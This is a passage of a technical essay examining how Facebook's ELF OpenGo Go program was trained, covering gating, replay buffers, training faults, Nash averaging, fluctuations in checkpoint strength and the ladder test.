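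So the two networks differed in how much data they had as well as in how the system selected them. For a team with fixed hardware and a deadline, the result is a strong argument against this form of gating. It does not show that selecting networks by test matches harms learning, because the networks were not compared after an equal number of games. DeepMind's fully trained programs were much closer in strength. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero when both had trained for 700,000 minibatches. Much of the gap after 12 hours may therefore exist because the ungated network was further along in its training.

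The choice of which test games to count can also subtly bias gating. Tian and colleagues warn against requesting 1,000 test games and counting the first 400 to finish. Short games finish first, so this favours networks that do well in short games. Their comparison scored only the two finished networks, so it doesn't show whether the gated one improved more smoothly, which is the usual argument for gating.

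### Games per minibatch

The main run generated about 13 games for every minibatch. Tian and colleagues found that training suffered when this ratio fell well below 10, probably because the network overfitted, learning peculiarities of the stored games instead of patterns that also hold in new ones. They used only one training machine because a second would have halved the ratio. Dropping the gate also helped, raising the ratio about one and a half times. In MiniZero, Wu and colleagues similarly increase the number of training steps in proportion to the number of new games.

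The ratio of games to minibatches can mislead when minibatches differ in size. AlphaZero played 30 games per minibatch and ELF OpenGo 13, but AlphaZero's minibatches contained twice as many positions. Training drew about 137 positions from each AlphaZero game and 154 from each ELF OpenGo game, so the two programs reused their data to nearly the same extent. AlphaGo Zero's training drew about 293 positions from each game, and the program became superhuman even though its seven games per minibatch were below Facebook's threshold. Training on all eight rotations and reflections of each position may have protected it from overfitting.

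The two published AlphaZero runs suggest that generating more games per minibatch helps. In the preprint, AlphaZero took 165,000 minibatches and eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. In the later article, it took only 74,000 minibatches but 30 hours. Both runs used 5,000 TPUs for self-play, so the later one probably generated several times as many games per minibatch. Facebook's threshold of 10 games per minibatch is less well documented, because Tian and colleagues published no training curves for lower ratios. The threshold is best read as a rule of thumb for their system.

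All these experiments are limited as evidence about ladders and fluctuating strength. Most compare single runs, which were short or used small networks, and they use win rate to measure the outcome. None measured the number of ladder mistakes under different settings or how much strength varied between checkpoints. A search that wins more games could still read ladders worse. Comparing single runs can also mislead. Tian mentions that training still worked about a third of the time when the positions in a minibatch were strongly correlated, so one run of each kind could easily give the wrong answer. Silver and colleagues report similar performance in all of AlphaZero's independent runs, which is reassuring about overall strength but not about any particular skill.

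### Three faults and how they arose

Some of the most informative results came from mistakes, including one involving batch normalization, a standard component that keeps the signals between a network's layers in a steady range. During training, it subtracts each signal's mean over the current minibatch and divides by the standard deviation. During play, it uses stored averages of these quantities, which standard software updates slightly at every training step.

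The weights also change at every step, so the averages partly describe earlier versions of the network. If each new minibatch contributes 10% to the average, about 35% of it still comes from minibatches more than ten steps old. Tian and colleagues found that the averages were often out of date and that the program played worse as a result. A network with stale averages also generates worse games for the replay buffer. To correct this, they paused training after every 1,000 minibatches, ran the network on 50 minibatches without changing its weights, and stored the plain average. Performance became noticeably better and more consistent. Stale averages can therefore make a program's strength fluctuate, but they are unlikely to explain the fluctuations that remained after this change.

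Another fault began early in training, when the network overestimated White's chances. As a result, Black resigned games that were not lost, and the replay buffer filled with White wins, which trained the network to rate White even higher. The games also became shorter and less varied.

The value loss fell during this phase. A falling loss is normally a sign of progress, but it can also fall because one side wins most of the stored games, even if the network has learned nothing about Go. For example, if White wins 90% of the games, a network that ignores the board and always gives White a value of 0.8 has an average value loss of 0.36, compared with 1 for the best constant value when each side wins half the games.

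The program guarded against premature resignation by adjusting its resignation threshold to keep the rate of mistaken resignations at 5%. But it estimated this rate from recent games, so the threshold reacted late, as Tian notes. In the paper, the team credits the recovery to sampling Black wins and White wins equally often, while in his slides Tian calls a large replay buffer the key. Either would weaken the feedback. Equal sampling has a small drawback, because it teaches the network that both colours win equally often even if White has an advantage.

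The last of the three faults, an accidental ablation, was that the team had multiplied the policy term of the loss by 1/362. There are 362 possible moves, so the code may have averaged the term over the moves instead of summing it. The value improved much faster than the policy, and the program reached amateur dan level, the level of a strong club player, then almost stopped improving. According to Tian's slides, it was about 2 dan, far below the professionals.

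Tian and colleagues infer that a search guided only by a value estimate has a fairly low ceiling in Go. That is plausible, given how much the search depends on the policy to follow a long forced sequence. But the network did have a policy, which was still learning very slowly. At a learning rate of 10⁻², dividing the policy term by 362 is roughly equivalent to training the policy-only layers at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, lower than in the last stage of the main run. It also made the penalty on large weights 362 times as heavy relative to the policy term. The mistake shows how badly a program can play with a poorly trained policy. A proper test of search without a policy would remove it and adjust the other settings to suit.

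### What doubling the rollouts gained

Tian and colleagues also measured how much the final model gained from more search. They had it play against itself with one side using twice as many rollouts as the other, at counts from 800 to 25,600. White won 80% to 90% of the games when it had the extra rollouts, and Black won 55% to 75% when it had them. Black's gain from doubling shrank as the counts rose and almost disappeared at the top of the range, which the team interpreted as a ceiling on the model's skill as Black.

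These win rates combine the effect of the extra rollouts with any advantage of playing White. Tian's slides give typical figures of about 85% for White and 65% for Black. If doubling the rollouts adds d Elo points and playing White adds a, then White's win rate gives d + a = 301 and Black's gives d − a = 108. Doubling therefore adds about 204 points for either colour, and playing White adds about 97. At equal rollouts, White would win about 64% of the games.

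The same calculation casts doubt on the ceiling. If Black wins 50% of games with doubled rollouts, d and a must be equal, and White's win rate of 80% to 90% puts each at 120 to 190 Elo points. Extra search still helps Black considerably, but only enough to offset White's advantage. The most likely cause of that advantage is the komi of 7.5 points, which Tian and colleagues also mention. If the komi is slightly too high, White wins with perfect play, and Black gets fewer chances as both sides improve.

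A player with twice the rollouts also has an unfair advantage against a copy of itself, because its search covers the lines the opponent is considering. The team therefore repeated the test with the prototype and the final model on opposite sides. Doubling the rollouts still added about 200 points.

### Was the network too small?

Tian and colleagues conclude from this gain that the network's capacity limits the program's strength. Their reasoning seems to be that search keeps finding better moves than the network suggests, and a network with spare capacity would already have learned to find those moves itself. Tian adds in his slides that 40-block networks are stronger than 20-block networks.

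The gain from more search doesn't by itself show that the network was too small, because any network that makes mistakes benefits from more search, including one that has trained too little or with poor settings. DeepMind's comparison of 40-block and 20-block AlphaGo Zero networks doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and the smaller one for three days on 4.9 million. When Facebook continued training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the network barely improved, which is consistent with a capacity limit but also with a shortage of varied games.

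One way to test the inference is to look for a stronger network of the same size. Wu, Wei and Wu trained one for their Go program CGI in *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020). It has 20 blocks and 256 filters, like ELF OpenGo's final model, and differs mainly in its output, which predicts the result for 31 values of komi. They first trained it with AlphaGo Zero's method until millions of further games brought no improvement. At that point it won 47% of its games against the final ELF OpenGo model.

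They then switched to population-based training, which adjusts settings while training continues. They made 16 copies of the network and gave each its own learning rate and its own weight for the value term of the loss. In each round:

1. The copies form eight random pairs, which together play 10,000 games.
2. Every copy trains on all the games.
3. Each copy plays six games against every other copy.
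4. Copies of the three best networks replace the three worst, and the system multiplies the replacements' settings by 0.8 or 1.2.

After 30 rounds the win rate against ELF OpenGo was 71.2%, and after 92 rounds it was 74.0%. A network that continued training without the population did not improve in 100 further rounds. The rise from 47% to 74% corresponds to about 200 Elo points, as much as ELF OpenGo gained from doubling its rollouts.

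This is good evidence that a network with 20 blocks and 256 filters had not reached its limit. The CGI network had stopped improving for millions of games before it gained those 200 points, so a plateau can be misleading. KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo by Wu's estimate, which also suggests that ELF OpenGo's training limited its strength. Network capacity must limit strength at some point, but the rollout experiment does not show that ELF OpenGo had reached that point.

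### What the population changed

It is less clear that better settings produced the gain. Wu and colleagues had finished the ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.00005 with a weight of 0.2 on the value term. They raised the learning rate to 0.0001 for the start of population-based training, and after 80 rounds its average was back at 0.00005. The average value weight rose to about 0.3 by round 40, then returned to 0.2. The settings ended almost where they had been when the network stopped improving. A temporary change in settings may have been enough to produce the gain, but population-based training also made other changes. The networks played against different opponents instead of themselves, tournaments removed the weakest, and 16 networks instead of one trained on each batch of games.

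On a 9-by-9 board, Wu and colleagues trained the population once without random changes to the settings, and once without either those changes or the replacement of weak networks. Both versions lost to the full method. In the version that kept the replacements, all the copies soon had the same settings, so the population lost much of its variety. The random changes therefore helped, at least with these networks of only three blocks and 64 filters.

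In the small-board runs, moderately favouring the value term helped, whereas Facebook's 1/362 mistake had favoured it by a factor of 362. Among eight networks trained separately with fixed settings, the strongest gave the value term twice the usual weight, and the two that gave it half the usual weight did worst. The population's average value weight rose to 7.5 before settling between 2 and 4.

Tian ended his slides by asking whether a population of networks might make training more stable. Wu and colleagues did not compare the stability of the two methods, but they found a reason to be careful when measuring it. At around round 160 on the small board, each of the eight separately trained networks lost more than half its games against at least one of the others. No single network was the strongest, so a network's apparent progress could depend on which opponent the researchers chose.

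## How strength rose and fell between checkpoints

The main run produced 1,500 checkpoints. Tian and colleagues played some of them against fixed opponents from outside the run, some against their immediate predecessors and some against one another. All these comparisons show that the network became much stronger, but they give different results for when it became weaker. Judging how much of the rise and fall was real requires some arithmetic.

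### Win rates against the prototype

The three fixed opponents came from the training of the April 2018 network. One was the prototype that had beaten the professionals, and the other two were earlier versions of it. Tian and colleagues put prototype-α at roughly the level of an advanced amateur and prototype-β at roughly that of a typical professional. The programs used 1,600 rollouts per move.

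The new network matched the prototype's strength after about 1 million minibatches, or around day 11 if training ran at an even pace. By the end of the run it won 60% of its games against the prototype, a lead of about 70 Elo points. Its results against the two weaker versions improved in a similar way, so the upward trend doesn't depend on the choice of opponent.

The win rates swung widely around that trend, even against the weaker versions. Tian calls this "zig-zag" in his slides. The team was surprised that the swings did not shrink after either cut in the learning rate. Tian and colleagues judged from the same curves that 250,000 minibatches at each learning rate, half the actual number, might have given similar performance.

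Another team saw much the same thing when it reproduced AlphaZero on Google's cloud computers, a project described in *Minigo*. In their run log, *Results*, the Minigo developers note that the strength of successive networks varied greatly in their tenth run, and that the spread seemed to grow as training went on, though they don't quantify it either. That run was about as large as Facebook's, with 22 million games and 865 networks. Because the Minigo team used its own code, a programming error at Facebook is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

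### Elo ratings added up along a chain

Tian and colleagues also rated the network by playing it only against its own checkpoints. They matched each checkpoint against the one 25,000 minibatches earlier and added up the Elo differences, then repeated this with checkpoints 50,000 minibatches apart. Both ratings climb almost throughout, and the one based on 25,000-minibatch intervals climbs higher.

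The team regards these ratings as inflated, because a checkpoint only has to beat its predecessor to gain points. The forum thread *LZ's progression* (2018) contains an example from Leela Zero. A user called Vargo listed eleven matches of 412 to 437 games each that linked an April network to one from May. The newer network won 54% to 59% of the games in each match. The combined odds implied that the last network should beat the first 93% of the time, a lead of 456 Elo points. It won 78 games in a direct match of 100, which corresponds to a lead of 220 points. The top of the 95% confidence interval, an 86% win rate, corresponds to about 315.

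Part of the excess came from luck. Leela Zero promoted a network only if it did well enough in a test match, so the chain includes lucky results and leaves out unlucky ones. Another user pointed out that a broken program playing at random would also produce a rising curve. If luck added three percentage points to each of the eleven results, it would account for the whole gap. This selection effect can't have occurred in ELF OpenGo, because its training had no such test and the team compared checkpoints at fixed intervals.

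In the same thread, Bill Spight gave a reason that does apply to ELF OpenGo. He said that playing Go well takes several skills, and a network trained to beat near-copies of itself may improve at the skills that decide those games without improving as much against other opponents.

The difference between Facebook's two chains looks like evidence for this, because under the Elo formula extra links should change nothing. Two steps of 70 points add up to one step of 140. For the early part of the run, however, the difference could also come from how one-sided matches are scored. If two checkpoints are 1,500 points apart, the stronger one will probably win all 100 games of a match. A scorer who gives the weaker one half a win, to avoid an infinite rating, records a lead of about 920 points. With a third checkpoint halfway between them, each step of 750 points is measurable and the chain adds up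 to roughly 1,500, in which case the dense chain is about right and the sparse one is too low.

### How Nash averaging works

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging to rate players whose results may be circular, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It needs a round robin, in which everyone plays everyone. For ELF OpenGo, Tian and colleagues used the checkpoints from the 50,000-minibatch chain, about 30 networks, which makes about 435 pairings.

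1. Convert each win rate into log-odds. If checkpoint i beats checkpoint j with probability p_ij, the entry in row i and column j of a matrix M is

   M_ij = ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij))

   A win rate of 50% gives 0, 60% gives 0.41 and 40% gives −0.41. One unit equals about 174 Elo points.

2. Find the equilibrium mixture. Imagine two managers who each send a checkpoint to play, chosen at random with probabilities they have fixed in advance. The equilibrium is a set of probabilities p* against which no checkpoint has positive log-odds on average. If several sets qualify, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

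3. Rate each checkpoint by its average log-odds against that mixture:

   n_i = Σ M_ij · p*_j, summed over all j

The highest rating is 0, which every checkpoint with weight in the mixture receives. These are the best networks in the tournament, and weaker ones have negative ratings.

Take three checkpoints, A, B and C, saved in that order. B beats A 60% of the time and C beats B 60% of the time, but A beats C 60% of the time. The matrix is:

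| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.41 | 0 | −0.41 |
| C | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

Chained Elo uses only matches between neighbouring checkpoints. It puts B 70 points above A and C about 140 points above A, and predicts that C will beat A 69% of the time, but C actually wins 40%. In Nash averaging, two managers each choose a checkpoint to play. A manager who favours one checkpoint loses to a manager who sends the one that beats it, so at equilibrium each manager picks each checkpoint a third of the time. A's rating is then (0 − 0.41 + 0.41)/3 = 0, and B and C also get 0, so this measure shows no progress.

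If C beat A 69% of the time, the two methods would agree. C would beat both A and B, so the mixture would consist of C alone, and the ratings would be −0.81 for A, −0.41 for B and 0 for C. This would put A about 140 Elo points behind C, and B about 70 behind. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of results exactly only if, for any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. In the circular example they add up to −1.22.

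Such cycles occur among Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of the original AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network, and Zen, a separate program. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version won every game against Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to a larger set of results predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found many cycles among human players rated between 1300 and 1700. But two versions of AlphaGo that choose moves by different means differ far more than two checkpoints from one training run, so these cases show only that cycles are possible.

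Nash averaging also ignores duplicates, which is useful for a long series of similar checkpoints. If a tournament contains ten near-copies of a weak network, an ordinary average raises the score of every network that beats them, whereas Nash averaging counts the copies as one player.

Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the method's equilibrium can jump when the data change only slightly. In the example, if C wins 49% of its games against A, the results still form a circle and all three checkpoints are rated 0. If C wins 51%, it beats both of the others and gets all the weight in the mixture. B's rating then drops to −0.41, or 70 Elo points below C, even though B's own results have not changed.

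### The dip between 300,000 and 400,000 minibatches

Tian and colleagues report that Nash averaging reveals losses of skill that the chained ratings don't show, especially between 300,000 and 400,000 minibatches. This period was in the first stage of training, before any cut in the learning rate.

If the network lost strength while its chained rating kept climbing, it was beating its recent predecessors while doing worse against the mixture. The Elo model cannot fit both results, but they don't form a circle. The mixture probably consists of late checkpoints, since those were the strongest, and a checkpoint from minibatch 400,000 may lose to them more heavily than one from minibatch 300,000 did. To complete the circle, the older checkpoint would also have to win their direct match. The round robin included that match, but the paper doesn't report the result. Both networks are public, so anyone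 with a graphics card could replay it.

The dip is also based on only three rated checkpoints, at 300,000, 350,000 and 400,000 minibatches, because checkpoints were rated every 50,000. If strength swings from one checkpoint to another, a weak one at 350,000 would be enough to produce a dip, even if the 49 unrated checkpoints on each side of it were stronger.

Ratings this early are also hard to measure. A Nash rating of −6 corresponds to a win rate of about 0.25%, or one win in 400 games. Such a network usually wins none of a 100-game match, which makes the log-odds infinite unless the score is corrected. A common correction adds half a win to each side, which gives −5.3 for no wins in 100 games and −4.2 for one, so a single lucky win raises the rating by about 190 Elo points. Averaging over several opponents in the mixture reduces the error, but not by much if only one or two late checkpoints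 have most of the weight.

Wu avoided this problem when he rated KataGo's versions against Leela Zero networks from many stages of training. He chose opponents with a frequency proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the expected win rate, so most games were between players of similar strength. Under that rule, a pairing with a win rate of 0.25% gets about a hundredth as many games as an even one.

### How large a swing could be chance

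A win rate varies more by chance when it is based on fewer games. Tian and colleagues do not report the number of games behind the win rates in any of their training curves. The table shows how much chance variation different numbers of games would produce for checkpoints that win about half their games.

| Games per checkpoint | Standard deviation of one win rate | Difference between two checkpoints needed to rule out chance |
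|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4 points |

The last column uses the usual 95% level, which applies to a single pair of checkpoints chosen in advance. Scanning hundreds of checkpoints for the largest drop requires a stricter limit.

Short matches can easily suggest a decline that may not be real. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), three late checkpoints of a chess program scored 51.5%, 52% and 44% over 100 games each against the same opponent. The fall from 52% to 44% corresponds to a loss of 56 Elo points, but the standard error of that difference is about 5.6 percentage points, so the drop could be chance. With a smaller search budget, the same three checkpoints scored 31%, 31.5% and 33%, a slight rise.

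The swings in Facebook's results are harder to dismiss as chance, because they also appeared against the weaker opponents. For a network that wins 95% of its games, the win rate over a 100-game match has a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points, less than half the figure for an even match. The best evidence that the swings were real would be similar results against different opponents. If a checkpoint did badly against the prototype only by chance, we wouldn't expect it to do badly against prototype-α and prototype-β as well. The paper plots all three win rates but doesn't calculate how closely they move together.

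Repeating matches would show whether the swings in strength are real. One checkpoint could play ten matches against the prototype, and ten neighbouring checkpoints could play one match each against it. If the results vary as much in the first set as in the second, the swings are noise. Any extra variation among the neighbours reflects real differences in strength.

Facebook's team trained its full-size network only once, so its results don't show whether another network trained the same way would falter at the same point. Repeating the whole run would test this. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), which studies chess and Go on a 9-by-9 board, trains each kind of program five times from different random starts, plays every checkpoint of every run against every other, and reports the highest and lowest ratings as well as the mean.

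### Noise in training

Each minibatch is a random sample, so each training step moves the weights partly in a random direction. In a simple model of training, the weights jitter around a good setting by an amount proportional to the square root of the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ should cut this jitter to a tenth. The swings in win rate did not shrink, which is good evidence against random training steps as their main cause.

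This evidence isn't conclusive, because playing strength need not change in proportion to changes in the weights. Between strong networks, a small change in how one of them evaluates a critical position can decide a game. But lower learning rates should have helped more with this cause than with the other possible ones.

In Minigo's training, a lower learning rate helped at first and then stopped helping. In the fifth run, performance improved sharply after a cut and then fell back almost completely. In the ninth, the best networks appeared after the first cut, and performance tapered off after the second. The team changed several other settings between and during runs, so the log doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate. Still, when a network improves and then gets worse at a constant learning rate, its training data is a more likely cause than random jitter.

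### Forgetting and the replay buffer

Those data changed quickly. At about 13 games per minibatch, ELF OpenGo's replay buffer of 500,000 games turned over completely every

500,000 / 13 ≈ 38,000 minibatches,

or about every ten hours. The whole run of 1.5 million minibatches went through the equivalent of 39 full buffers. Two checkpoints 50,000 minibatches apart had no stored games in common when the team saved them. The dip, if it lasted for 100,000 minibatches, outlasted two and a half buffers.

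A network can therefore lose a skill it once had. Suppose both sides in self-play begin to avoid a certain kind of fight because they have found openings that do not lead to it. Within 38,000 minibatches, the buffer contains almost no examples of such fights. Training can then change the weights that handled them to suit the remaining positions, and the network isn't penalized for playing these fights badly until an opponent starts one. A predecessor trained on similar games won't do so, but an outside opponent or a checkpoint from another stage of training might.

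This would explain why chained ratings miss a decline. Uberdude described a similar possibility in the Leela Zero thread, in which three versions beat each other in a circle because one reads ladders well, another is good at capturing races and the third has the best overall judgement. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play suits games in which one rating per player explains all the results, because a network that beats its latest opponent has also improved against everyone else. In other games, a network can beat a long series of opponents and end up where it began.

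*Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) describes a program for Tablut, a smaller game than Go in which one side attacks and the other defends, and names forgetting as one of the two hardest problems. For 75 rounds of training, the network won 70% to 80% of its games against a pool of past checkpoints, playing either side. By round 100, it won 86% as the attacker but only 52% as the defender. Its overall Elo rating kept rising, so that rating did not show that its play as the defender was getting worse.

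The evidence for forgetting in ELF OpenGo is indirect. The buffer was short enough to allow forgetting, and the Nash ratings are consistent with it, but Tian and colleagues don't identify any skill that the program had at minibatch 300,000 and had lost by 400,000. In the smooth AlphaGo Zero run that Plaat describes, the buffer took about 71,000 minibatches to turn over, nearly twice as long as ELF OpenGo's. The slower turnover might have helped keep that run smooth, and so might the gate.

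### Half a million more minibatches at 10⁻⁵

After the main run, Tian and colleagues continued training to 2 million minibatches at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a thousandth of the initial rate. The extension brought little improvement and made training unstable, with large swings.

The ELF OpenGo paper attributes this to a lack of variety in the self-play games, either because the network had reached its limit or because the low learning rate made successive networks almost identical. In his slides, Tian describes how the problem would reinforce itself, as similar networks fill the replay buffer with similar games and the network overfits to them.

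The learning rates give a rough idea of how similar the networks were. Multiply the learning rate by the number of minibatches to get a measure of how far the weights can move. Between two neighbouring checkpoints in the first stage, that is 1,000 × 10⁻² = 10. In the extension, it takes 38,000 minibatches to fill the buffer, and 38,000 × 10⁻⁵ is only 0.38. All the networks whose games were in the buffer at one time therefore differed much less than two neighbours did early in the run. (This assumes that the loss pulls on the weights with similar force in both stages, so only the order of magnitude means anything.)

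Training drew about 154 positions from each game of roughly 140 moves, so it used each position about once. Repeated positions therefore can't explain any overfitting. The cause would have to be similarity between the games, because half a million games by nearly the same player repeat much of the same information.

But if neighbouring networks had nearly the same weights, they should have made nearly the same moves, so it is odd that their strength varied so much. Perhaps strength drifted slowly over hundreds of thousands of minibatches, and the swings were between distant checkpoints. Or perhaps some of the swings were measurement noise, which does not depend on the learning rate. The team's explanation holds only if strength drifted slowly, and comparing neighbouring checkpoints from the extension would test this.

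Tian and colleagues suggest using a larger buffer when the learning rate is low. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) mentions AlphaZero.jl, an AlphaZero implementation whose buffer starts small, so that the random games of the first hours soon drop out, and grows later to stabilize learning. A larger buffer keeps older games, however. A buffer of 2 million games would have covered about 154,000 minibatches of ELF OpenGo's run, and the network would have learned partly from the results and search probabilities of weaker players.

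Training was steadier with more varied games in *SkyNet* (2026), a paper on games with hidden information. With four self-play games per training round, win rates swung between 25% and 87.5%. With 32 games per round, a pool of different opponents and a schedule for the amount of search, the standard deviation fell to about 7 points. *SkyNet* made all three changes at once, so it is unclear which of them helped. Both 25% and 87.5% are multiples of one eighth, so the early test matches may have had only eight or sixteen games. If so, chance alone would have produced much of the swing.

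Lack of variety is thus a plausible cause of the trouble in the extension. It explains the first stage of the main run less well, because the weights were changing quickly then and the buffer held games by clearly different networks. Forgetting fits that stage better, since a fast-changing network can lose a skill within a few buffers of games. A larger buffer should help with both problems, but a higher learning rate would add variety and might make forgetting worse.

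### Choosing the final model

Because strength swung so much, the last checkpoint was not necessarily the best. Tian and colleagues played checkpoints against one another and chose the one from minibatch 1.29 million as their final model. They rate it about 150 Elo points above the prototype, which corresponds to a 70% win rate. The network from the end of the run won 60% of its games against the prototype, a lead of 70 points.

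So either the network lost about 80 points in the last 210,000 minibatches, or part of the difference comes from selecting the checkpoint that scored best. Suppose the 30 best late checkpoints were equally strong and each really beat the prototype 60% of the time. In matches of 100 games, the luckiest of the 30 would score about 70%, enough to produce the entire gap. With 400 games each, the luckiest would score about 65%, and its apparent lead would be about 110 points. This bias would disappear if the team played a fresh match after choosing a checkpoint, but the paper doesn't explain how the team got the figure of 150. The safest estimate of the final model's lead is between 70 and 150 points.

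Results against Leela Zero do not show whether sixteen days of training from scratch gave a stronger network than further training of the prototype. According to PyTorch's *Releases*, the page from which Facebook distributed its networks, v1 is the prototype trained for about 250,000 more minibatches at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, while v2, the final model, is entirely new. In Uberdude's 2019 forum thread, a user counted 34 wins for v2 in 94 games against Leela Zero's network 204, and Uberdude gave a win rate of 33.5% for v1 against network 200. The 95% confidence interval for v2's win rate runs from about 26% to 46%, which includes v1's rate, and the opponents were different.

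### Agreement with professional moves

Some measurements barely changed while the win rates rose and fell. Tian and colleagues checked how often the network's predicted move matched the professional's in 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015. Agreement reached about 46% by minibatch 125,000, a twelfth of the way through the run, and then levelled off. Nearly all of the network's later rise to superhuman strength came without any improvement in predicting professional moves.

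This measure has a standard error below 0.2 percentage points, because a thousand games contain well over 100,000 moves. But it is insensitive to the changes that decide games. Each side plays 100 moves in a 200-move game, so a network that changes its choice in 1% of positions plays about one different move per game. That move may be enough to lose, but the network's agreement with professionals can change by one percentage point at most. The network may also gain agreement in many positions and lose it in many others with little effect on the 46% figure.

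Facebook AI Research took the result as further evidence that many professional moves are not the best. The level of agreement alone does not show this, because many positions have several equally good moves and even two perfect players could often disagree. The evidence has to come from the network's victories over professionals.

### Opening, middle game and endgame

The team also expected the network to learn the endgame before the opening. It plays randomly at first, and the search gets reliable information only near the end of a game, where it can reach the final score. Better endgame play should then make evaluations of slightly earlier positions more accurate, and so on back to the opening.

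To test this, Tian and colleagues divided games into moves 1 to 60, 61 to 120 and 121 to 180, and followed the first 500,000 minibatches of training. For each part, they measured how often the network's move matched the prototype's in self-play games and the professional's in human games. The opening lagged slightly, which they traced to overfitting at the start of training. The two later parts progressed at almost the same rate. The final levels of agreement differed because opening positions allow more reasonable choices.

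The result is weaker evidence against backward learning than it appears. In a game of 250 moves, moves 121 to 180 are mostly middle game, and resignations removed most real endgames from the training data. If knowledge spread back from the last 50 moves, it could have reached both later parts before agreement visibly rose in either. The paper calls the trend weak, but Facebook AI Research's announcement presents learning from the end of the game as a characteristic of the program, in contrast to human learning.

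Tian and colleagues suggest that the network's design lets it quickly master easy positions at every stage of the game and then work on the hard ones. If so, a small number of difficult positions would decide games between late checkpoints, and an average over all moves would barely change as the network got better or worse at those positions.

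## Ladders: the 100-position test and its explanations

Ladders barely affect an average over all moves, because even a game decided by one contains only a few positions where a player has to judge it. Tian and colleagues therefore tested ladders separately, on positions from 100 games, at checkpoints throughout the main training run. The network improved, but its results rose and fell, and it still made mistakes at the end. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (2025) cites this as an example of the gaps in superhuman programs. The ELF OpenGo paper extends the finding to all moves that need long look-ahead, but the team tested only ladders.

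### One hundred games from a public server

The positions come from games that Facebook's prototype played on the Computer Go Server, where Go programs play one another. Tian and colleagues collected 100 of these games that contained ladders and took the decisive position from each. They used rotations and mirror images to turn each position into eight, making 800 in all. Checkpoints from the main run then chose a move in each position, once with 1,600 rollouts and once with 6,400, and the team recorded the share of "mistake moves".

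The paper calls the collection a test suite for difficult ladder scenarios, so the positions are harder than the average ladder. The mistake rate therefore doesn't show how often the program misplays ladders in ordinary games. A program that avoids ladders, as Tian believed this one did, would rarely reach such positions.

The source of the positions also makes it hard to compare the new network with the prototype. Suppose two programs each misplay 20% of all ladders, and their mistakes are unrelated. On positions chosen because the first program failed, the first misplays all of them and the second misplays 20%, although they are equally good at ladders. The paper doesn't say whether the team chose positions that the prototype had misplayed. Comparisons between checkpoints of the main run are less affected, since none of them played the original games.

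### What counts as a mistake

The paper does not define "mistake move". The term could cover every move except the right one, or only the blunder that the ladder punishes, such as running when the ladder works. The published graph fits the narrower meaning better. An untrained network chooses almost at random among hundreds of legal moves, so under the broader meaning its mistake rate would start near 100%, but the graph's scale is marked only from 0 to 60%. The curves might leave out the earliest checkpoints. The team released the positions and the networks, so anyone can check by rerunning the test.

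Under the narrower meaning, a network passes whenever it plays elsewhere, whether or not it has read the ladder, so the result depends heavily on the mix of positions. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum thread started by the Australian amateur xela, Uberdude recalled that Leela Zero's mid-2018 networks tended to treat ladders as working, while ELF OpenGo's tended to treat them as broken, so each went wrong where its assumption was false.

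If a test had 80 working ladders and 20 broken ones, a network that treated every ladder as broken would get 80% wrong. If further training made it treat every ladder as working, it would get 20% wrong, even though it still couldn't read ladders. Equal numbers of both kinds would prevent this, but Tian and colleagues don't report the mix. Part of the rise and fall in their curves could therefore come from a shifting bias towards or against ladders.

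### Worse after each cut in the learning rate

Tian and colleagues plot the results as two curves, one for each number of rollouts, and give no mistake rate in the text for any checkpoint. They write that ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed fixed. It got worse after each cut in the rate, at 500,000 and 1 million minibatches, and then recovered. Using 6,400 rollouts instead of 1,600 generally helped, but mistakes remained.

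The setbacks are surprising because a smaller learning rate should do less to disturb what the network has learned. Ladder play also recovered without the rate going back up, so a low rate doesn't in itself prevent good ladder play, and whatever caused the setbacks was temporary and accompanied the change in rate.

Another possible explanation is the restarts, not the learning rate itself. The team stopped and restarted the training system each time it cut the rate, and the paper doesn't mention whether the stored games survived. The replay buffer consisted of 50 queues, and each needed only 200 games before training could begin. If the buffer started empty, the network may have trained at first on as few as 10,000 games, a fiftieth of the usual number. Tian and colleagues warn that a network quickly overfits when it starts on a very small set of games. Skill in rare situations such as ladders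 would probably suffer first, then return as the buffer filled.

The drop after each learning rate cut could also be coincidence. The run had only two cuts, and a fluctuating curve that was equally likely to rise or fall after any given point would fall after both in one run out of four. The later extension to 2 million minibatches began with a third cut, to 10⁻⁵, but the paper includes no ladder results from it.

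### How precise the test is

With 100 independent positions, a mistake rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Using all eight rotated and mirrored versions of each position would reduce this to 1.4 points if the 800 positions were independent, but they are not. If the network always answered all eight versions alike, the standard error would still be 4 points.

The 800 positions are partly independent, because a convolutional network doesn't automatically treat a rotated board like the original. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examined a Leela Zero network and found separate mechanisms for ladders in each of the four diagonal directions. A network can therefore handle a ladder that runs to the upper right and misplay the same ladder running to the lower left. If the correlation between versions of a position is 0.5, the 800 positions are equivalent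 to about 180 independent ones, and the standard error is 3 points.

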